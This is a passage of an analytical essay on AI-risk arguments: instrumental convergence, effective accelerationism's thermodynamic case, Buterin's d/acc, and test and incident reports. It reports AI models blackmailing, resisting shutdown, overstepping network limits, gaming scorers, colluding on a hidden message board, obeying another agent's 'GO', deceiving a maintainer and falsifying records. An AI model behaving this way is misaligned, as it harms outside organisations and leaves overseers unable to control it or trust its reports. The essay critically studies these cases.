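They have two theses to explain why it might, both named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant system could therefore have a goal that people would find pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis counters the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be wise and kind. It is only about what is possible, and it gives no reason to expect a machine to be hostile.

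The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost anything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the case four years earlier in *The basic AI drives* (2008), arguing that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully".

The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to protect its scoring rule, because if someone edited the rule to prefer draughts, the robot would play less chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It could also place copies of itself in different locations, so that losing one would matter less. Omohundro calls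 these tendencies drives, but he doesn't mean instincts. A system can act against one, but it will do worse at its goal.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew follows the reasoning easily, whereas people at his early lectures stood up, red in the face, to shout at him about it. The arithmetic is certainly simple. Imagine a program that earns one point for each of ten tasks, with a 30 per cent chance that someone will stop it after the fifth. If it does nothing about this, its expected score is

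0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 points.

Now suppose it can prevent the stop by giving up one task. It then completes the other nine for certain and gets 9 points. A program that picks the plan with the higher expected score will prevent the stop, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct and its scoring rule gives no points for staying on.

If the chance of a stop is *p*, the program's expected score is 10 − 5*p* points when it does nothing to prevent the stop. This equals 9 when *p* is 20 per cent. Below that figure, preventing the stop loses more points than it gains, so the program leaves people free to stop it. The calculation is the same whether the tasks are poems or cancer treatments, which is why Bostrom and Omohundro expect the same behaviour from systems with very different goals.

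Engineers could change the sum by deducting two points for interfering. That would leave the program with 7, so it would do better to leave the stop alone. But the penalty applies only if somebody notices the interference. If the chance of that is *q*, interfering is worth 9 − 2*q* points on average, which is more than the 8.5 for leaving the stop alone whenever *q* is below 25 per cent. They could also credit a stopped program with the tasks it didn't get to finish. It would then score 10 whether or not anyone stopped it, and would have no reason to spend a task on preventing the stop.

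These repairs are easy in an example with ten tasks and one written rule. They are much harder when the goal, if there is one, came from training and is encoded in billions of numbers that engineers can't yet interpret reliably.

### The best case for the investors' side

The toaster comparison fails, but there are better arguments for Andreessen's conclusion. The most obvious is that people build language models to produce likely text, not to compare expected scores and take the highest, as the ten-task program does. Critics of Omohundro have long suspected that his argument is about a kind of machine that doesn't exist. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, interprets him as claiming that existing kinds of AI systems will treat their goals as justifying any means.

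Chess is an awkward example for Omohundro if he means that having a goal is enough to make a program resist being shut down. Real chess engines have a simple goal and play superbly, but they don't resist when you close the program. They wouldn't resist with unlimited computing power either, because they search only over moves on the board. Omohundro's robot is different because it can act in the world and its picture of the world includes its own off switch. The danger he describes therefore requires a system that pursues a goal, has a wide choice of actions, and has some understanding that people might stop it.

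In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says that asking for the "most" of anything, such as money, leads a strong optimiser to seek power and resources. That suggests asking for "enough" instead, but a modest target helps only if the program can reach it before anyone is likely to step in. A ten-task program that needs only five points will get them whether or not someone stops it, so it has no reason to prevent the stop. One that needs nine points gets them 70 per cent of the time if it does nothing and every time if it prevents the stop.

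The defence based on language models was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A chatbot back then mostly answered a question and waited for the next one, so it had no sixth task to protect. Companies now sell agents that work towards a goal for hours, and train them partly on whether they finish the job. This doesn't make an agent a perfect maximiser, but the ten-task sum only requires that it fairly consistently tends to finish more of the work, and that it can see a stop coming and prevent it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents behave that way.

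Another defence uses the most plausible part of Andreessen's remark about evolution. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power with it. In their view, people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals whose status affected how many offspring they left. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating others. Pinker says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that intelligence doesn't settle an agent's goals, but the two draw nearly opposite conclusions from this idea.

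Pinker and LeCun are probably right that a machine wouldn't seek power for its own sake unless something in its training favoured that. This rules out the conquering movie robot that Andreessen makes fun of. But the ten-task program still prevents itself from being stopped, though it has no wish to dominate, just as an orangutan with no interest in status still defends itself and looks for food.

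Andreessen discussed evolution and the alignment problem with Harris in *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023), a podcast episode released on 28 June, three weeks after the essay came out. In his essay, Andreessen asks where a machine would get the motive to kill people. Harris had argued in a 2016 talk that a machine could destroy us without any ill will, as builders destroy an anthill that is in the way of a house. If Harris is right, showing that AI lacks our evolved aggression does little to show that it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar point about survival when they came on the podcast: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead."

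Some philosophers who accept this way of reasoning think it proves much less than Bostrom supposed. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, which fits the ten-task program, and to preserve its desires and keep its options open. He didn't find a general tendency to do the other things on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he concluded that the results give weak support at best to a prediction of catastrophe. David Thorstad has criticised the theorems meant to show that AI systems will seek power. He objects that even if something is useful for many goals, an agent may not pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control.

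Thorstad's objection is a good one, as the ten-task program shows. Preventing the stop adds at most 1.5 points to the program's expected score, so it will give up one task to do that, but not two. As long as people can fight back, overpowering humanity would take far more than 1.5 points could justify. It would take less as a system became more capable than the people who might stop it, though it is hard to say how much less. An investor could accept that programs can have aims and still argue that AI won't become that capable for a long time, or that engineers will have learned to control it by then. That would be a reasonable case for a low estimate of the risk, but it would have to rest on evidence about the systems themselves.

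## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

Effective accelerationists start from thermodynamics rather than from evidence about AI systems, and argue that the universe favours growing, intelligent civilisations. If they are right, people who want to slow AI down are resisting something close to a law of nature.

### The founding texts

Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, introduced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records the replies, several of which asked what e/acc was. The argument from physics followed on 10 July, when Jezos and the also pseudonymous bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They describe the notes as quickly put together, so it would be unfair to expect the rigour of a journal article, but the movement's larger claims depend on them.

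The argument begins with free energy, which is energy that can still do work, such as that in sunlight or petrol. Using it produces waste heat and raises entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same from outside. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Jezos and bayeslord borrow the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a steady supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more of it. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this well.

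They then extend the idea to life and intelligence. In their view, life copies itself because more copies use up free energy faster, and intelligence helps life find more resources. They see companies and states as larger organisms that do the same. They also call capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever of these organisms are useful. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

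Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses roughly the power available on its planet, a Type II uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III uses the output of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later put the scale into a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives a K of 0.73, and each full step up the scale takes ten billion times more power. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone's life is going well, and a civilisation without a single human being could score highly on it.

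### What England's work shows

England's work builds on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming a process that gives off heat, then comparing its probability with that of the same film running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT).

Here Q is the heat that goes into the surroundings, T is their temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A billiard ball rolling to a stop gives off vastly more heat, which is why nobody ever sees the warmth of the table set it rolling again.

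This relation compares a process with its own reversal, but e/acc needs a comparison between different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, worked one out. For two possible outcomes, A and B, from the same starting point, their result is roughly

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = ΔN + ΔR + ΔH − ΔF,

where each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. N is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. R is the logarithm of the chance of going back to the start, which is higher when no large energy barrier is in the way. H is the average heat given off along the way, in units of kT, and F corrects for how much that heat varies from one run to the next.

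If A gives off 5 units more heat than B and everything else is equal, A is about 150 (e⁵) times as likely. This is presumably the exponential favour that Jezos and bayeslord have in mind. But if A is also behind a barrier that lowers R by 8, the total is −3 and B is about 20 times as likely as A. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the equation guarantees that heat will outweigh the other terms. Perunov and colleagues describe several competing effects, and add that the route with the highest average heat isn't necessarily likely, because the heat may also vary a great deal.

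Their simplest example is a particle in the middle of three resting places in a row, with equal barriers on both sides. When an outside force makes the left-hand place and its barrier rise and fall in a particular rhythm, the particle jumps left more often, giving off heat as it does. They had to contrive the rhythm to keep the chance of jumping back equal from both sides. The example shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it determines what happens in nature.

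The theory also concerns the heat a system gives off while reaching a state, and the system may use much less energy once it gets there. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, cites a simulated chemical system in which England and two colleagues found that the final states were worse at absorbing work than earlier ones. This result is awkward for a movement that expects ever greater energy use. Marsh accepts the mathematics but calls England's idea "still somewhat controversial", because its link to physical systems isn't clear.

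The theory is also not specific to life. Perunov and colleagues stress that their argument does not rely on reproduction or natural selection, so it should apply to lifeless matter as well. Even a sympathetic essay, Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, suggests that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

### Trees, fires and black holes

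Even if outcomes that give off more heat always won, intelligence might not prevail, because many mindless things turn free energy into heat very effectively. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a tree as an example. The tree absorbs sunlight and eventually gives the energy off as heat, but bare soil would have turned the same sunlight into heat anyway. Mercury has no life, yet it receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth.

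A defender of e/acc could reply that energy per kilogram is what matters, but while people exceed the Sun on that measure, a burning log far exceeds people. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, or more than one watt per kilogram. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a log that burns up in an hour gives off about 4,000. The second law also doesn't determine how fast anything happens. Burning petrol would raise entropy, yet petrol can sit in a tank for years until something lights it.

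The comparison with black holes is worse for e/acc, because if entropy were the goal, the best use for a civilisation would be to drop it into one. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, and black holes hold far more entropy than all the stars. The LessWrong post considers bacteria that eat and multiply, and finds that throwing their food into a black hole left by a dead star would create more entropy than any number of generations could by eating it.

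Nobody in e/acc wants that. Jezos and bayeslord start with matter that converts free energy into entropy, but when they describe the "will of the universe", they say civilisations convert free energy into "utility". Utility is a much better goal, but England's equation doesn't include it.

Effective accelerationists also argue for markets using the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members' fitness varies more. Regulation reduces variety, they argue, so it slows adaptation. But fitness in this sense is only success at multiplying, and a company can grow by inventing a medicine or by dumping its waste in a river. Their better argument, which doesn't depend on physics or biology, is that regulators work with poor information and simple models of a chaotic society. That is a good reason to distrust grand plans, but also a reason to distrust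 anyone who is sure that going as fast as possible will end well.

### From "is" to "ought"

The final step, from what the universe favours to what people should do, is open to the philosopher David Hume's objection that facts about what happens don't by themselves establish what ought to happen. Epoché Magazine (2021) gives the example of someone who sees a rabbit strolling about and can't conclude from this that it should be. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil.

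The LessWrong post also argues that if the tendency towards growth is as inescapable as gravity is for someone falling out of an aeroplane, it needs no help from a movement. If people can resist it, they need some other reason to go along with it.

Accelerationists reply that people who resist growth will lose to those who don't. Jezos and bayeslord argue that an adaptive system will outperform a static one in the long run, and others in the movement extend this to morality, arguing that the surviving values will be those that help their holders grow. This is their best argument, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Anyone who wants their values to last has a reason to avoid falling too far behind.

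It is much less clear that this means going as fast as possible. Imagine a civilisation that grows by 3 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying itself, and another that grows by 2 per cent a year with no such risk. After 500 years the faster one would be about 130 times as large as the other if it survived, but its chance of surviving that long is less than 1 per cent. Among thousands of such pairs, a few lucky fast civilisations would end up the largest, and growing faster would seem to have been the right choice. Humanity is only one civilisation, so it can't count on being lucky.

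The contrast between adaptive and static systems is also too stark. A country that tests AI models before release can still change in every other way, and it may adapt better if the tests turn up something it needs to know.

### Survival or succession

People in e/acc often predict that AI won't wipe out humanity, because competition among many AI systems will keep any of them from taking over. Evidence could show that prediction to be wrong. They also often claim that it wouldn't be a loss if machines eventually replaced us. This can sound like the first claim, but it is a judgement about what matters, and someone who holds it may welcome an outcome that others call an existential catastrophe.

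Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They believe that intelligence must move to non-biological forms to reach the stars, and they compare attachment to human bodies with the old belief that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. They add that we would never have existed if earlier species had been able to stop evolution from branching away from them. That is true, but we don't usually think an earlier species would have been wrong to save itself.

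These views don't imply that accelerationists want AI to kill anyone. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls that charge a smear and says Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill people, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. People might also move into machines gradually and by choice, rather than being killed.

But the successor view is comforting only if the successors are conscious. Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about intelligent "zombies", machines that feel nothing, because conscious machines would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this, and chess engines, which beat conscious players, are at least a small counterexample. If unfeeling machines can also win at business and war, competition could leave a universe full of activity but without conscious beings.

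An accelerationist's low estimate of doom may therefore depend on leaving replacement out of the definition, as Narayanan's did. Andreessen, however, wants people to multiply and stay in charge, even though 404 Media reports that he used the e/acc label and linked to two of the movement's leaders in his manifesto.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees that most technology has made life better and that delaying it can lead to deaths, but he considers AI an exception because it could become more capable than people. He calls the science-fiction idea of a superintelligence that submits to humans "an incredibly unstable balance" (quoted in ForkLog).

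He named his approach d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised" and "differential". He wants people to put more effort into technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, rather than speed everything up equally. His examples include better air filtration and vaccines against pandemics, and software that programmers can mathematically prove free of certain flaws. He is also wary of people who would give one company or government control of AI. According to Unchained, he thinks both camps have too many plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

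Buterin wants to make sure that defence keeps up with attack, which Andreessen had simply trusted it to do. But many technologies serve both. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and better air filters would do little against a machine that outwits its operators. Buterin seems to recognise this. In a follow-up in January 2025 he made two proposals that few people in e/acc would call acceleration. He suggested legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that wasn't enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

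### The movement by 2026

The e/acc label was most fashionable in 2023, when Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added it to their social media profiles. By that September, people were joking about how many offshoots it had, as Studio Dirt recorded. After Trump won the 2024 election, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of deregulation, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism. Sympathisers have since joined the federal government.

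Opposition to slowing AI development has outlasted the argument from physics. When Sacks, Huang and Zuckerberg argued against a slowdown in 2026, they talked about China, competition and companies' incentives rather than entropy. Verdon's posts have become more partisan, and in November 2026 he claimed that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

He has also applied thermodynamics more practically at Extropic, which he founded with Trevor McCourt in 2022 and which raised $14.1 million the following year. Ordinary computer chips suppress the random jitter that heat causes in their circuits. Extropic is designing chips that use this jitter to flip bits between 0 and 1 at probabilities the engineers can set. Many AI programs need large numbers of random samples, and the company hopes to produce them with far less energy than today's chips need.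 Engineers can test that claim by measuring the chips' power use, but they have no such test for claims about the will of the universe. Success would also mean getting more out of each unit of energy rather than using up as much of it as possible.

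## What tests and incidents show about AI systems acting against instructions

Andreessen says that people own and control AI, and Huang says that it is "completely in our control". Both men are claiming that an AI system does only what people tell it to do, and that people can stop it if it does something else. Researchers have been testing the first claim since at least 2024, and in 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several companies that had not agreed to take part in a test.

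Researchers choose the situation in a test, so they can repeat it and count how often a model misbehaves, but they may choose one that would rarely occur in practice. Incidents really happened, but nobody can rerun them, and most of the records belong to the company whose system was responsible. Much of the evidence from both tests and incidents comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Saying that an agent "believed" something is shorthand for what it wrote there and doesn't imply that it felt anything.

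### Blackmail at an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment. Its researchers had models from several companies play an AI assistant at an invented firm, and gave them a goal and access to emails. A model could learn from the emails that an employee might block its goal and was having an affair. According to the technology site VentureBeat, leading models resorted to blackmail 65 to 96 per cent of the time when the scenario combined a conflict over goals with a threat to replace the model. Some models leaked defence blueprints and, in the most extreme scenarios, took actions that could have killed someone.

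Models in this study attempted blackmail many times without being told to. Even one clear case is enough to refute the claim that AI never does anything people haven't asked for. But the study doesn't show how often an assistant at a real company would try blackmail, because the test left the models few other options.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour in less dramatic settings. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong engine. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of its games, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 8 per cent. In another test, researchers asked models to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems, and the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command.

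### The comparison with apes

Summerfield and colleagues don't think such results justify strong claims in either direction. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and compare the research with attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

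Researchers may be prompting AI models in much the same way. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and got him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots by falsely claiming to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. They make a similar complaint about the blackmail study. According to that study's own supplementary material, the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of meeting its goal.

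They also want researchers to run proper controls. Suppose a researcher tells a model to solve as many problems as it can, no matter what, and then tells it to shut down. If it sometimes keeps working, it may be resisting its operators or just handling contradictory orders badly. Giving another model two contradictory orders about which dessert to recommend could help show which. If its responses are just as inconsistent, much of what made the first test seem threatening was the shutdown scenario.

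Models may also be imitating stories. The text they learn from is full of people who lie and blackmail, and Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. This is a good reason not to infer that the model secretly wants to blackmail people. It reassures me much less about what the model might do, because an actor's gun is a prop, while an agent with access to a company's email can send a real threat. Summerfield and colleagues themselves list the schemes in the training text as one reason a model might really scheme.

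Their paper weakens arguments that quote the 96 per cent figure as a forecast, but it does not support Huang's estimate of zero. They say they want better experiments because they take the risks seriously, possibly including existential ones.

### A test that reached real people

A year later, the same institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where agents had to solve security challenges such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 of the 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

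| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

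This case avoids one of the main objections to the blackmail study, because nobody had written a story in which deceiving a stranger was the only way forward. But AISI had made misbehaviour easier. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

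Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, but that isn't a reliable rate even for this test. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the nine runs weren't independent. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and that it can't yet be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants your wish in a way you would have forbidden if you had thought of it. AISI had told the agent to solve the challenge, so a defender of Andreessen could say that, in a sense, it did what it was told. But if "it does only what people tell it" covers deceiving a stranger whom nobody had mentioned, the claim is not very reassuring.

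### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss. OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks to measure how well its models could break into software. To pass a task, an agent had to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these turned out to be impossible.

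OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. Two researchers from METR, which studies what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

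Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the program would also check how they had obtained each flag. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier, in July, that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

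The agents broke into another company to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on, and their scores didn't improve. The incident is quite close to what people who warn about AI describe, because the agents did this much damage without malice, in pursuit of a test score. They showed no sign of hatred or a wish to rule anyone. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own report told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

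Some of the agents also recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF" (HF is Hugging Face), and stopped. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

OpenAI quotes one agent that refused to join the attack and called it "clearly unethical", and says that a few took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly took part.

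The incident only partly fits the theory of instrumental convergence. As Omohundro would have expected, the agents collected passwords, access and information that would be useful for many purposes. But some of them also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. Omohundro's chess robot would have protected itself, but these agents seem to have cared more about the group's project, or at least acted as if they did.

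OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training rewarded them for it. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to behave the same way in July. This is the same problem with tampering and test scores discussed in the argument about "just math", on a much larger scale.

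### Could people have stopped it?

OpenAI's findings support Huang's remark that better containment and monitoring could have prevented the year's security incidents. The company had run the test without the protections it gives customers, and when it later added its usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though the company made this estimate itself and already knew what to look for.

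One OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board, though their repairs happened to erase it. The agents built another on 8 July, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't lead the company to the agents until 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had shut the agents out and publicly reported the attack, and the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

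The agents had also begun to falsify records people would use to check on them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they noticed involved small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people. But a false record misleads anyone who reads it, and the researchers say they may have missed more convincing forgeries.

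Their report isn't fully independent evidence. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove anything that wasn't already public, though they say they noted any important removals. They also had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their finding about motive relies heavily on the chains of thought of the agents they investigated, and Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how well such text reflects what drives a model. I trust the counts of agents and messages more than any account of why the agents acted.

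### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the access.

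These cases are weaker evidence of disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The models therefore mistook the real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal.

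That explanation fits some of the models better than others. Opus 4.7, the oldest, came to recognise in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged. The software ran on 15 real systems. The newest model, which Anthropic was using only for research, worked out that its target was real and stopped.

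Anthropic is somewhat hopeful because the newest model behaved best. It may be right, but it acknowledges that three unplanned incidents with different tasks can't establish a trend. An outside expert told Chan, an Associated Press reporter, that nobody should be surprised when an AI that can choose its own methods meets its goal in a way its makers didn't intend.

According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers went against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked their results. The problem therefore isn't confined to one company or one faulty test. Estimating how common it is would also require the number of times agents did as they were asked, which is presumably very large.

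### How the investors responded

Much of the early response from investors and executives was about open-source models. Hugging Face had wanted to defend itself with the best American models, but used Chinese ones because of the American models' restrictions on security work. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that within days, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Huang's first post on X shared an Nvidia-led letter in favour of open models. Musk replied "Jensen is right", and Zuckerberg called open source "a positive and important force".

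They had a point about defence, because a company under attack at night can't wait for a rival's permission to use a model. But they conceded in their letter that once a developer releases an open model, it is "beyond the original developer's control". OpenAI could stop its agents because they were running on computers it managed. If thousands of people had downloaded the same model, nobody could have switched off every copy. It is hard to offer open models as the remedy and also say that AI is completely in our control.

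Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. He also collected arguments from people on Bluesky who dismissed the attack. One said it was a "category error" to see intent in a statistical process, which is almost exactly Andreessen's argument, and another said the attack was marketing. The marketing theory is hard to believe, since Hugging Face reported the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. These people weren't investors, and it would be unfair to blame Andreessen or Sacks for their arguments.

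Sacks joined the argument about open models by accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy for objecting when competitors train on its models' output. In his September interview with CBS News, he asked of Amodei, "Why are you acting like this is something that you can't control?" He also said that the companies shouldn't make the public afraid that they were doing a bad job. But OpenAI had done a bad job in July, and the public had an interest in knowing about it.

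His advice not to build what you can't control is more defensible. OpenAI partly did this after the attack by pausing some of the training for its next models and keeping its largest planned run on hold. Sacks told CBS News that he wanted to "proceed safely" rather than stop. By August, OpenAI had concluded that proceeding safely required stopping some of its work.

The investors' best reply is that companies run tests to find faults, and that they found these before the faults killed anyone. Aviation became safe in much the same way. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests and training in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and AISI is tightening its controls on internet access. But AI agents, unlike aircraft, can look for ways around an inspection, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security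 alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### From a break-in to extinction

None of these agents came close to threatening humanity. The ones that attacked Hugging Face never found a general way to fool the scorer, and they often got in one another's way. Hugging Face could cut off their access. To cause human extinction, AI systems would have to keep going after people noticed and tried hard to stop them, and they would need a way to kill people who were nowhere near a computer.

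What the agents couldn't do in July offers only limited reassurance. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls sceptics who used to say that AI might be dangerous if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies later found. The added computing power is a reason to expect more capable agents, but it doesn't show what those agents will do.

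A rough calculation shows how far the incidents should change someone's mind. Suppose you had thought there was a 1 per cent chance that AI would eventually escape human control for good. If you think a year like 2026 is twice as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, your estimate should rise to about 2 per cent. If you think it is ten times as likely, it should rise to about 9 per cent. And if you had expected to see agents cheat and break into things either way, because new software always goes wrong, it should stay at 1 per cent. (The figures are only for illustration.)

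Someone who starts with an estimate of exactly zero has no way to raise it in response to evidence, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero, and that is a good reason not to start there. The evidence counts much more heavily against the claim that AI does only what people tell it than against a low estimate, because hundreds of agents acted against their instructions, which the claim had ruled out.

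Wijk and colleagues didn't get to investigate whether the same agents would have done something much worse if it had seemed to help, and the answer would be the most useful evidence. Some agents refused to join the attack, which suggests that some limits held. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how firm those limits were, because the company has cut off access to the model behind most of the attack, and even the investigators couldn't query it.

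## The moral panic charge and the record of past warnings

Andreessen calls the alarm about AI a moral panic, and Sacks says it is almost one. The break-ins of 2026 don't prove them wrong, because a panic is a reaction out of proportion to the danger, and people can overreact to something that really happened. Andreessen thinks history shows that people are overreacting to AI, since every important new technology has set off a panic.

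### What sociologists mean by it

At Easter 1964, British teenagers known as mods and rockers caused disturbances in the seaside town of Clacton, and much of the establishment reacted as if the country were collapsing. The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied that reaction in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He described how a group or event comes to look like a threat to society's values, newspapers stereotype it, and "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" rush to defend those values. The episode then fades, though it may lead to new laws.

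According to Garland's *On the concept of moral panic* (2008), young sociologists of that time often felt closer to the rule-breakers than to the police. When they called something a moral panic, they meant that the problem was smaller than people thought and that the moralising was the real trouble. People now routinely use the phrase in public debate, often without the kind of research Cohen did.

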